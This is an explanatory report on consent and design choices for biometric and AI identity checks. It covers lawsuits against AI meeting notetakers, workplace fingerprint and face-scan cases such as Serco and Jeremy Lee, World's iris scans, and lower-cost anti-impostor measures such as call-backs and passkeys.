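Wiretap laws restrict recording or intercepting a conversation without consent, whether or not the software identifies anyone. US federal law generally requires consent from only one participant, which the person who turned on the software can give. California requires it from everyone in a confidential conversation.

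In the most important ruling on AI notetakers so far, Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims against Otter.ai under wiretap law, California privacy law and Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA) proceed on 13 August 2026 (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Otter joins meetings without everyone's consent, makes voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings and trains its AI on the recordings. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Several plaintiffs failed to show that they could reasonably have expected privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026).

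Otter argued that it merely works for the meeting host, like a tape recorder. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Lee found it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept conversations and used them to develop its own products. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Otter may still win on the facts.

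Another notetaker, Granola, captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers instead of joining the meeting as a visible bot. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, quote its website as advertising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." A Florida woman who had never used Granola sued in July after someone else's copy allegedly recorded her. She argues that recording people this way breaks California law, and that the customer's consent therefore can't excuse Granola under federal law. Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the user's video, but only if the customer turns these on, and people without accounts can't opt out of its using anonymised meeting data to improve its models (Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

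Meta won a voiceprint case in California on 15 September 2026. Nicholas Robinson, a Messenger user, had sued under an anti-hacking law, but Judge Charles Breyer ruled that he had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026). The separate BIPA case continues (Kimery, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, 2026). The two outcomes are compatible because BIPA requires a specific written notice and release, while a hacking claim fails if the user authorised the access in general terms. Robinson's case also offers companies little help with guests like Cruz, who accepted no terms.

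A generally worded disclosure may not satisfy BIPA, even when someone has knowingly enrolled their voice. Amazon told users of Alexa's Voice ID that the device would learn to recognise them, but not that it was collecting a voiceprint. An Illinois federal court called the question "a close call" and let the users' claim proceed (Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*). The class could include nearly 1.2 million people, according to Legal Newsline.

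### Three kinds of impostor check

A detector that checks only whether a voice is synthetic probably doesn't require a BIPA release from each participant. If it looks for traces of machine generation and can't tell one human speaker from another, its output reveals less than the age and gender estimates in *Zellmer*. A vendor that also sells voiceprint authentication, as Pindrop does, would have a harder time proving that its detector can't tell speakers apart, because it has the technology to identify people.

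Wiretap law is the bigger problem for such a detector, since an outside company receives everyone's speech as they talk. California courts disagree about whether the law covers any company that could use the conversation for its own purposes or only one that does, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In November 2025 a federal judge in California let a case proceed against Invoca, whose software analyses calls for businesses. Detection vendors have a good reason to train on customers' meetings, because fakes keep changing, but training on conversations got Otter into trouble. An employer with participants in California should get everyone's consent to the detector, and a contract that forbids the vendor from reusing the audio would reduce the risk further.

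The law is least settled for a liveness test that stores nothing. *Zellmer* suggests that no release is necessary if the test returns only a pass or fail and computes nothing that could identify a person. But the judges expressly left open whether creating biometric data and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. A test that maps the depth of a face also looks more like a "scan of face geometry", the statute's term, than the abstract numbers Facebook computed.

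The closest comparison is a case about face filters in Meta's Messenger apps. Meta said it neither stored biometric data nor used it to identify anyone. An Illinois federal judge let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Meta could link face scans to account names (Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*). A liveness test in a meeting where people log in under their own names could face the same argument. The company running the test should probably get a release, unless the test runs entirely on the participant's device and the company never receives the data. Samsung won its case for roughly that reason.

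An organisation that uses a tool to compare speakers with enrolled voices needs a release from everyone it enrols, unless an exemption such as the one for financial institutions applies. It is less clear whether guests must consent. If the tool checks every speaker against a list of enrolled staff, it has to compute a template of each guest's voice to find out that the guest isn't on the list. Guests are then in Zellmer's position and may fall outside BIPA in the Ninth Circuit, but Illinois courts could disagree. The organisation can mostly avoid the question by checking only the voice on the tile of someone who claims to be an enrolled person. At Arup, for example, the software could have checked the supposed chief financial officer without analysing the employee watching him.

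The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is easier to apply to the first two tools. Its special restrictions cover biometric data that an organisation processes to identify someone uniquely, so why the organisation uses a tool matters more than what the tool can do. A voice recording is still personal data, and the organisation needs a lawful basis for processing it.

### Asking a whole meeting

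| Way of asking | Who agrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host clicks to accept | Only the host | A host can't ordinarily sign a release for a guest |
| A banner during the meeting | Nobody expressly | It may leave out what the tool collects, and late arrivals may miss it |
| A prompt to each participant before joining | Each person who sees it | One refusal can keep the person out or the tool off |
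| A prompt with a way to join without analysis | Each person who accepts | An impostor can choose not to be analysed |

Companies often leave consent to the host. Otter tells customers in its privacy policy to obtain it from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", a duty few customers are likely to discover. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) advises companies to ask participants directly or to build products that nobody can use without consent. An organisation that deploys a notetaker may be liable alongside the vendor, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions*.

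A banner at least reaches the guests, but in the Zoom case, those without accounts allegedly saw only a message that AI Companion had been turned on. The message didn't mention voiceprints or how long Zoom keeps them, and it didn't ask for a release, so it would not satisfy BIPA if the software does make voiceprints. It may do more under wiretap law, because someone who reads a notice and keeps talking has arguably consented, but the wording still matters. A woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that her call would be recorded, and is now suing SoundHound, the AI company that answered, because she says nobody told her that it was involved or would use the call for its own purposes.

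A prompt shown before people join can meet BIPA's requirements, because an electronic signature is enough. It should name the vendor, state whether the software makes a voiceprint or face template, and give the purpose and deletion date. People who dial in need a spoken version. If several people share a laptop in a meeting room, the prompt reaches only the person who clicks it.

Requiring everyone to agree before the tool can run would often stop it running. If each of 12 participants independently has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them do is

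$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so nearly half of such meetings would include someone who refuses. If the host's answer is to exclude whoever refuses, the prompt is hardly a request, especially for an employee who has to attend.

Letting people join without analysis avoids this. Notetaking software can do so easily when each participant has a separate audio stream, because it can skip the streams of people who opt out. Offering this choice may also help the company in court. Bleicher and Landis describe a July 2026 ruling in which a federal judge found that Gmail and Google Meet users could not seek an injunction over Google's Gemini features because they could switch the features off themselves. However, a guest in someone else's meeting usually cannot switch the analysis off.

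Letting people join without analysis leaves a loophole in an impostor check, because a fraudster would choose that option. The host can close most of it by marking anyone who declines as unverified and refusing to act on their payment instructions until someone has called back on a known number. People who have come only to listen or give an opinion can then decline with little inconvenience.

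## When can a worker or customer freely agree to a check?

A meeting guest has a real choice about a check if declining only means waiting for a phone call, but an employee who would lose her job for declining does not, even if both see the same prompt. Biometric laws differ mostly in how much weight they give to the consequences of refusing.

### What makes consent valid

Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time. When an organisation uses biometric data to identify someone, consent must also be explicit, so carrying on without objecting doesn't count as consent.

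Suppose the new employee verifying herself from home agrees to a face match. Her consent is informed if she knows who will hold her face template and for how long. It is specific if it covers only comparing her selfie with her passport, so her employer can't later use the log to track her attendance. It is freely given if she could have refused without suffering for it. Withdrawing consent also has to be as easy as giving it.

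Workers usually can't freely agree to an employer's check. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, warned in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, so most employers should rely on another legal ground. The guidelines allow exceptions when staff can refuse without penalty. For example, if a film crew comes to an office, the employer can ask staff for consent to appear, provided that anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves.

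Customers can usually agree more freely than workers, but a company's dominance in its market can limit that freedom. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that dominance doesn't automatically invalidate users' consent. It also held that users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for the alternative.

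BIPA requires much less. An employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, so a worker's signature is valid even if she had no other way to stay employed. The Act does not require that people be free to refuse, and it gives them no general right to withdraw consent.

### Serco's clocking-in machines

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in Britain on behalf of community trusts, introduced biometric attendance checks at 38 of them in May 2017, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Staff clocked in and out using facial recognition, and two centres also used fingerprints. On 23 February 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ordered Serco Leisure to stop. The ICO (2024) found that the company and the trusts had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees.

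Instead of relying on consent, Serco argued that it needed the scans to pay staff correctly under their contracts and had a legitimate interest in doing so. The UK GDPR requires a further justification for using biometric data, and for that Serco cited its duties under employment law. *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest Enforcement Notice*, by another law firm, TLT, explains why these arguments failed. The regulator accepted that Serco had to record attendance but not that it had to scan faces to do it, because swipe cards or timesheets might have worked. Serco replied that staff could abuse those methods, but gave no evidence of widespread abuse. It also did not name the employment laws it was relying on until late in the investigation, and it assessed the competing interests after the investigation had begun.

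Freedom to refuse still mattered because the law also requires processing to be fair. Serco presented the scan as a requirement for getting paid and did not proactively offer an alternative. It told staff that it expected them to use the system and could discipline them if they refused. The ICO concluded that employees were unlikely to feel able to say no, given the imbalance of power.

The ICO gave Serco and the trusts three months to stop the scans and destroy any biometric data that the law did not require them to keep. It did not fine them, and the order included no compensation for staff.

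Serco said that it had consulted staff beforehand, that the technology had been "well-received" and that outside lawyers had approved it, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. The regulator received only one complaint, according to TLT, and began investigating because one of its own employees noticed the machines at a leisure centre. The lack of complaints seems to support Serco's account, but people who risk discipline for refusing a scan may also think it unwise to complain about one. The domestic workers in Jordan stopped objecting to cameras as the cameras multiplied, which is another reason not to read silence as approval.

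In Illinois, Serco could have run the same system lawfully by collecting signed releases and following BIPA's rules on retention and security, without having to explain why a swipe card wasn't good enough.

### Jeremy Lee and the sawmill scanner

Jeremy Lee had worked for about three years as a casual general hand at a sawmill in Queensland when his employer, Superior Wood, announced in October 2017 that staff would have to clock in with fingerprint scanners. Lee declined to register and kept signing the paper attendance book. He objected that the company could not guarantee nobody else would access his biometric data. A manager told him the scanners were going ahead and that "he had a decision to make". Superior Wood dismissed him in February 2018 after a verbal warning and two written ones.

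Lee took his case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and lost at first. The commissioner thought he was entitled to withhold consent but had failed to follow a reasonable workplace policy by doing so. Three members of the tribunal reversed that decision on appeal in *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2019).

Australian privacy law lets a company collect biometric data for automated identification only if the person consents and the collection is reasonably necessary for the company's work. Superior Wood relied on an exemption for employee records. The appeal bench held that the exemption covers only records an employer already has. Ordering Lee to give a fingerprint without his consent was therefore unlawful, and his refusal was not a valid reason to sack him.

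The bench also reasoned that if Lee had given in after the company threatened to dismiss him, his consent would probably not have been genuine, because a right to consent is meaningless without a right to refuse. This is almost the opposite of BIPA's rule, under which a threat of dismissal does not invalidate a signed consent.

Superior Wood also had a weak case that the scanners were necessary. Its supplier had offered key fobs and swipe cards, and the bench found no evidence that the company had considered them. The bench accepted the company's claim that the scanners could help show who was on site in an emergency, but when a fire alarm went off in January 2018, staff used the paper sheets to check who was there. There was no evidence that Lee had ever falsified his hours. The company had no privacy policy and had not told him which other firms were likely to have access to his data.

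Under the exemption, once an employer holds a fingerprint, Australia's Privacy Act no longer regulates how the employer uses or discloses it for purposes directly related to the employment. Consent at collection was therefore almost the only control over the data that the act gave Lee. This makes the company's threat more serious than it would be under the GDPR, where employees keep their rights after they agree.

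Lee won his case but did not get his job back. A commissioner awarded him A$24,117.08 plus pension contributions, in effect the legal maximum and about a third of the A$72,000 he said he had lost in income. He appealed because he wanted to return to work. In the Fair Work Commission's *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2020), a new bench agreed that the commissioner had overlooked his good record and the fact that he had done nothing to deserve dismissal. It heard the question again but refused to reinstate him. Mondaq's *When is reinstatement an appropriate remedy for unfair dismissal* reports that the bench thought the relationship was beyond repair after Lee had made unsupported accusations of theft and coercion against the company and its managing director and turned down an unconditional payment of $25,000.

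Meanwhile, the rest of the workforce was using the scanners. The tribunal did not uphold Lee's wider argument that the company had collected his colleagues' fingerprints by unlawful and unfair means. His case establishes that an Australian employer can't sack someone for withholding consent, but a worker who can't afford to lose a year's wages by refusing a scan may reasonably doubt how much the ruling protects them.

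### Colorado's four purposes

Colorado has tried to separate the checks an employer may insist on from those it may only request. Its rule took effect on 1 July 2025. Argento, Gordon and colleagues, in *Implications for Employers of Colorado's New Biometrics Law*, explain that an employer can make biometric consent a condition of a job only in order to:

- control access to secure places, equipment and software;
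- record the start and end of the working day, and breaks of more than 30 minutes;
- improve or monitor workplace safety or security;
- protect the public in an emergency.

For anything else, the employer must accept a refusal and can't retaliate. Consent has to be an affirmative act, so a notice on the wall is not enough. Employers don't need consent to collect biometrics when a worker should reasonably expect it from the job description, as a security guard might, or when it is part of a reasonable identification requirement for applicants.

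Serco and Superior Wood could both have required their scans in Colorado, because the law lets employers require them for clocking in. It also lets employers require the most common identity check on remote staff, a face match before they open a secure application. But employers can't use this permission to keep biometric data for tracking an employee's current location or how long she spends in an application. That would matter for continuous verification, since a face check every five minutes produces that kind of record. An employer might try to justify a deepfake detector as security monitoring instead, and that purpose is worded broadly enough to make the argument plausible.

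The law may also cover liveness checks that BIPA arguably misses, because its definition of a biometric identifier includes data that could be processed to identify someone, even if the employer doesn't intend to do so. Argento and colleagues think the law could cover even software that measures a face to see whether the person is smiling.

National Law Review's *Colorado Rolls Out Updated Privacy Rules Ahead of 2025 CPA Amendments* notes that businesses in Colorado generally have to renew consent every two years, but employers need to ask again only if they want to use the biometrics for a new purpose. An employee who agreed in her first week, when she was least likely to object, may never be asked again.

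The law carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and exempts financial institutions and government bodies. An older clause in the same statute excludes data kept for employment records. Argento and colleagues point out that, read literally, this clause could remove much of the new protection for workers.

Customers have a firmer right to refuse. In Colorado, a business can't deny someone service for withholding biometric consent unless it needs the biometric to provide the service, according to Mondaq's *Colorado expands protections for biometric information under the Colorado Privacy Act*. A car rental firm might argue that it needs a face match to hand over a car booked and unlocked by phone, and a customer could answer that showing a licence at the counter would do. The outcome depends on whether "the service" means renting a car or renting one without meeting staff.

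Other states have rules that apply at job interviews. Maryland requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses facial recognition to make a template of her face during an interview, which would cover many checks on remote candidates. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Maine law that requires employers to notify staff of monitoring and tell applicants about it at interview. An applicant with another offer can refuse more easily if she learns of the monitoring before she takes the job than if she is told in her first week.

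### World's iris scans

Customers can often refuse a check, so objections to their consent tend to be about how the company obtained it. World's iris scans have drawn most of these objections in one place or another.

Worldcoin's payments for eye scans have caused it the most trouble. In 2023 Kenyans queued to have their eyes scanned in return for cryptocurrency worth roughly US$50, until the government suspended the scheme that August. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that consent obtained through these payments was invalid and that the company had not carried out the impact assessment the law required. It ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days. Brazil's data protection authority banned the company from paying for scans in January 2025, reasoning that money could interfere with a free decision, especially for people in need. The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist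 order on similar grounds that October, according to The Next Web.

Payment alone doesn't invalidate consent, since people can freely agree to paid jobs and paid medical trials. But cash now may distract people from a risk that is remote and hard to picture. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) reports an experiment at MIT in which students offered free pizza became more willing to hand over their friends' real email addresses, including students who said they cared about privacy. Fifty dollars is a much stronger inducement for someone on a low income than a pizza is for an MIT student, and critics cited by The Next Web say that World's recruitment has disproportionately targeted poorer communities.

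Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected that World informed people poorly about its scans. Investigators visited World's premises in Hong Kong, where 8,302 people had enrolled, and found that the privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese. Staff operating the scanners neither explained the documents nor warned people about the risks. The commissioner also found some of the collection unnecessary, because World photographed faces partly to establish that participants were human, which its staff could see for themselves. In May 2024 the commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in Hong Kong.

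Spain's regulator halted World's scans in March 2024 after complaints that the company gave people inadequate information, enrolled minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. World called the regulator's claims inaccurate and went to court, but the judges refused to lift the order while the case continued. Portugal imposed a 90-day suspension later that month over similar complaints. Children may not understand what they are agreeing to, and in many countries they can't legally consent alone. An operator that pays people to enrol without checking their ages will almost certainly sign up some children. World introduced age checks at its scanning sites.

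Withdrawal is the hardest of these objections to meet because it conflicts with the product's purpose. To stop people enrolling twice, World has to keep a record that lets it recognise a returning iris. If it deletes that record as soon as someone withdraws, they can enrol again and collect a second credential. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it, which took World's users a few minutes. In 2024 World began letting users delete their iris codes, the numerical templates computed from their scans, but only after a six-month waiting period.

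World answers regulators mainly by describing how it protects the data. It says it encrypts the images of a person's irises and stores them only on her phone. It splits the iris code into pieces held by separate organisations, so that none of them can read it. In a simplified example, the code 1011 is combined with a random string, 0110, by writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. One organisation holds 0110 and another holds 1101. Neither learns anything about the original code from its own piece, but together they can compute whether a new iris matches it. World argues that data in this form is anonymous. If so, the GDPR would not apply to it and nobody would have a right to have it deleted.

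Bavaria's regulator, which handles World's case for the EU because the company's European base is there, was not persuaded. In December 2024 it ordered World to set up a GDPR-compliant deletion procedure, obtain explicit consent for some kinds of processing, and delete some data it had collected earlier without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, asking the courts to decide when data protected in this way counts as anonymous. Its argument is reasonable, because a thief can't use one piece of a split code. But the system as a whole can still recognise a person whenever she returns, and she may object to that even if no single organisation knows who she is.

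Spain issued a formal warning to World in February 2026 over breaches of the GDPR and inadequate risk assessments. By April, when Zoom announced that it would offer World's check in meetings, the company had also faced investigations or suspensions in Argentina and Indonesia, according to The Next Web. None of these cases concerned an employer that tells staff to enrol. An employee in that position would have no payment influencing her decision, but she would face the same pressure as Serco's staff.

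### How often people refuse

A right to refuse helps only people who know they have it and feel able to use it. American airports are a useful test because refusing there should have few consequences. The Transportation Security Administration photographs travellers at security checkpoints and compares them with their identity documents. Anyone can decline and have an officer do the comparison by eye instead, without losing their place in the queue.

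Few people seem to decline a check. When Delta Air Lines introduced face recognition at its international terminal in Atlanta in 2018, it reported that fewer than 2% of passengers opted out. Many travellers probably prefer a quicker queue, but some may not have known they had a choice. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, found that privacy notices for border officials' face checks on international travellers were not always on display and gave limited information about how to opt out. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, collected travellers' accounts of domestic checkpoints for *Comply to Fly?* (2025), and most of these travellers said officers had not told them they could refuse. People who send reports to a campaign group are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so these accounts can't establish how common the problem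 is.

Experiments with consent screens suggest that a low refusal rate is weak evidence of what people want. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) tested different cookie notices on 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Such a large shift from an extra click or two suggests that many participants had no firm view about tracking.

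Longer explanations often go unread. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. The terms let the network share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses. The students had little at stake and might have read more carefully if asked for an iris scan, but most people see a verification notice when they are in a hurry to do something else.

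Even a clear, spoken reminder that people can refuse may not make their consent freer when another person makes the request. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for the experimenter to search in another room, and 100 of 103 agreed. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. In a second study, telling participants that they had the right to say no did not significantly change how many complied or how free they felt.

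The experimenter was a stranger with no power over anyone's wages. If people find it that hard to refuse a stranger, an employee will probably find it harder to refuse a manager who asks for a face scan. The manager, like the people who only imagined the request, will probably overestimate how free the employee feels to refuse. A prompt on a screen should put less social pressure on the employee than a person does, though the employee may still wonder who will see the answer.

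### Five ways consent fails

These cases involve five distinct failures, and a longer notice would fix only one of them.

| Failure | Case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | Katelin Cruz, who alleges that a notetaker analysed her voice in someone else's meeting | A request addressed to her |
| Could not refuse | Serco's staff, who risked discipline | Another way to clock in |
| Not told enough | People who enrolled with World in Hong Kong | An explanation in a language they could read |
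| Paid to agree | People who enrolled with World in Kenya | A decision without a cash inducement |
| Could not withdraw | World's users in Spain and Portugal, according to complaints in 2024 | A working way to have the data deleted |

One person can suffer several of these failures. Lee was not told who would have access to his data, and he would have been sacked for refusing even if he had been told. The first failure is the easiest for an organisation to miss, because people it never asked have had no chance to refuse.

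### Necessity against autonomy

Some privacy scholars and regulators conclude that consent is the wrong test for most biometric checks. They would instead require the organisation to show that the check addresses a real problem, that nothing less intrusive would solve it and that the benefit is worth the burden. The ICO took this approach in its decision on Serco, as did the Hong Kong finding that World did not need to photograph people's faces when its staff could see them.

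This approach puts the work on the organisation, which knows what its system does and can afford to assess it. A customer opening an account can't estimate the chance that a vendor she has never heard of will lose her passport scan in three years. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to imagine and people have reason to take the decision seriously. A face scan before a large transfer might meet these conditions, but a prompt before every meeting almost certainly would not.

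An organisation that uses a check to catch impostors has to attach some consequence to refusal, or fraudsters will simply decline. But a serious consequence makes everyone else's consent less free. British law partly recognises this problem by allowing organisations to process biometric data without consent to prevent or detect unlawful acts, but only where asking for consent would defeat that purpose and there is a substantial public interest. A bank fighting account fraud is much more likely to meet that standard than a firm that wants to scan faces at its weekly meetings.

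Defenders of consent reply that somebody else then decides what a person has to accept, and that these judgements are unreliable. The first commissioner in Lee's case had "no hesitation" in finding the scanners reasonably necessary, but the appeal bench, considering the same sawmill and scanners, found the evidence for necessity uncompelling. An employer that had a better lawyer and addressed key fobs in its case might have won.

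Lee might then have lost his whole case. The bench accepted that if the order had been lawful, the company might reasonably have refused to exempt one man out of about 400. The first commissioner also thought Lee was wrong to fear that someone could reconstruct his fingerprint from the stored data. People whose worries others find eccentric tend to lose under a test of necessity or reasonableness, but a right to refuse protects them because they don't have to convince anyone.

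Regulators also limit people's autonomy when they forbid what people want. Some Kenyans presumably understood the offer well enough and preferred US$50 to keeping an image of their irises private. Invalidating their consent because they needed the money takes away an option and gives them nothing in return.

The consent and necessity tests can be combined. Australian law requires both, and Lee's employer failed both. Colorado's legislature decides which purposes justify compulsion and leaves the rest to the individual. Where an employer or a benefits office can punish refusal, necessity is the better test, because a signature given under threat shows only that the person needed the job or the money. Calling that signature "consent" is misleading, since the person has really just been given a notice. Where someone can walk away without losing much, her agreement should normally be enough,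 and a regulator who overrides it should have to identify a harm that she can't undo or that falls on other people.

World's offer is a hard case because people could refuse it, but the result of accepting was hard to undo. Brazil's response was less drastic than Kenya's because it banned only the payment. Anyone who wanted the credential for its own sake could still be scanned and get one.

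## Which designs stop impostors at the lowest cost to everyone else?

A check passes a necessity test only if nothing less intrusive would work, so an organisation worried about impostors should first ask whether it needs biometrics. If it does, it has to choose how often to check, where to store the biometric templates, and what happens to people who refuse the check or fail it.

### Call-backs, second approvers and passkeys

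The cheapest protection against an Arup-style fraud is a phone call. An employee who is told to make a payment looks up the requester in the company directory and calls them. The FBI has long advised companies to confirm payment requests in person or on a number they already have. The number has to come from a record older than the request, since fraudsters put their own numbers in email signatures. A call-back works however convincing the deepfake is, because the impostor controls the video but usually not the real executive's phone. It fails if criminals have taken over that number, for instance by persuading the phone company to move it to a new SIM card, or if the real executive is stealing.

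Asking a question that only the real person should be able to answer is a weaker version of the same idea. In July 2024 a Ferrari manager reportedly took a call from someone using a cloned voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The manager asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Someone who had been reading Vigna's email might have known the answer. The evidence for call-backs and questions is mostly cases like this one and official advice, because frauds that fail this way seldom appear in statistics.

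A second approver helps if she checks the request herself. If an impostor has a 20% chance of fooling any one person, he has a 4% chance of fooling two people who judge the request independently. If the second person signs because the first already has, the impostor's chance stays close to 20%. Requiring two approvals also doesn't stop an intruder who has both approvers' logins.

Passkeys make logins much harder to steal. A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, called keys, that replaces a password. The user's device holds the private key and the service holds the public key. When the user logs in, the service sends a random challenge. She unlocks her device with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The service then checks the signature with the public key. The browser uses each passkey only on the website that created it, so a fake login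 page gets nothing useful. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account. A device-bound credential, such as one on a small hardware security key, can't leave its device.

There is better evidence for this method than for call-backs. In research Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted account takeover attempts, prompts on the user's phone stopped 90%, and security keys stopped all of them. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017.

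A fake chief financial officer on a video call doesn't need to log in to anything, so a passkey stops him only if the company requires one to release the money. European payment rules already require something similar for most online payments, where the customer's approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If Arup had required its CFO to approve large transfers this way, the fraudsters would have needed the real CFO to sign for each of the 15 transfers.

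The weak point of strong credentials is the process for resetting them when someone loses her phone. The attackers who disrupted MGM Resorts' casinos in 2023 reportedly began by phoning the IT help desk and posing as an employee. If a company resets credentials for any plausible caller, impostors can target the help desk instead.

Meeting people once in person addresses a different fraud, in which an applicant uses somebody else's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, revealed that it had hired a North Korean IT worker who had passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen American identity. In January 2025 the FBI advised employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person. An employer that meets a new employee, inspects her passport and hands her a security key reliably links the person to the credential without computing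 a template of her face. She could still lend the key to somebody else. The visit also requires a day of travel, which is a greater burden than a selfie for someone who is disabled, cares for a relative or lives abroad.

### One check or 1,920 a month

Most of these methods work at a single moment, when someone logs in or approves a payment. Vendors of biometric checks often recommend using them this way too. Zoom, for example, presented Deep Face as a tool for critical moments such as financial approvals and healthcare consultations. A firm that checks less often also wrongly rejects fewer genuine people.

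Continuous checks have the advantage of catching handovers between two people, but occasional surprise checks catch most of these too. Suppose a stand-in does a remote employee's job for a share $f$ of her hours, and the employer makes $n$ checks at random times. If each check works perfectly, the chance that at least one of them catches the stand-in is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If the stand-in does half the work, five checks have about a 97% chance of catching him, so weekly checks would probably expose him in just over a month. A face check every five minutes of an eight-hour day comes to 1,920 checks in a month of 20 working days.

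The formula assumes that the stand-in can't fetch the real employee in time. If she is in the next room, she can take the selfie and hand the laptop back, and only continuous matching would detect the swap. That is a narrow case, and an employer who suspects it could ask her to come to an office. A month is also far too long to wait if the stand-in can move money, which is another reason to check payments as well as people.

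### Chetu and nine hours on camera

A Dutch court considered continuous webcam monitoring in 2022, in a case about supervision rather than impersonation. That August, Chetu, a Florida software company, told a telemarketer in the Netherlands to join a "Corrective Action Program", share his screen and keep his webcam on while he worked. He shared his screen but refused to turn on the camera, saying he was uncomfortable with a camera monitoring him for nine hours a day and that Chetu could already see everything he did on his laptop. Chetu dismissed him for refusing to work and for insubordination. The court awarded him about €75,000, according to the BBC's *Court win for man fired for not keeping webcam on*.

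Chetu argued that the webcam was no different from a manager watching the employee in an office. The judge disagreed, citing the European Court of Human Rights' view that video surveillance of an employee is a considerable intrusion into private life, and found no sufficient justification for it. Buren (2023), a law firm that published a Japanese translation of the judgment, explains that repeated refusals could in principle have amounted to persistent disobedience. The dismissal failed because the instruction was unreasonable, given the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not decide the case under the GDPR.

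The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Chetu had closed its Dutch operation before the case began and did not appear, so the judge accepted the employee's account of the facts. Local law also mattered. TechRadar's *is this the perfect excuse not to activate your webcam* points out that a company in Florida may not need to give any reason for a dismissal. An employer with evidence of handovers would have a better justification than Chetu offered, but that evidence would justify a few seconds of video at a time much more easily than nine hours of it.

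### Matching on the phone

When a firm does need a face match, doing it on the employee's phone greatly reduces the data the firm has to hold. The phone computes a template of her face when she sets up face recognition and keeps it in protected hardware. When the company's app asks for a check, the phone compares her live face with the template and, if they match, unlocks a private key and signs the request. The company receives the signature, and a thief who breaks into its servers finds public keys, which can't be used to impersonate anyone.

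The company then has to trust the phone. A phone will accept any face that its owner enrols, so the person it recognises might be the employee's husband. Deep Face avoids this problem by comparing the live face with an image that the Orb has signed. An employer could do something similar by supervising the enrolment in person. A firm that does neither is checking only that someone holds the phone and can unlock it. That is often enough for a payment, but it does not catch a handover between two people who trust each other.

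### Samsung, Barnett and Apple Photos

Storage also affects whether a company has to comply with BIPA. Two federal cases about similar photo apps came out differently in August and September 2026.

Samsung's Gallery app scans the photos on a phone, makes a template of each face and groups pictures of the same person. Users sued, saying that they could not turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for their consent. In August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (reproduced on FindLaw). Illinois's biometric privacy law applies to companies that possess, collect, capture or otherwise obtain biometric data. The judges concluded from earlier Illinois decisions that all of these words require some control over the data, and that supplying the software is not enough.

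The judges compared Samsung's app to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to project a scene onto paper. An artist can capture a face with one, but the company that sold it does not control the portrait. The users had not alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the templates, or that the templates were stored anywhere except on their own devices. Users could back up photos to Samsung's cloud before September 2021, but the judges would not infer that the templates went with the photos. A line in Samsung's privacy policy saying that the company "may collect" biometrics didn't persuade them either.

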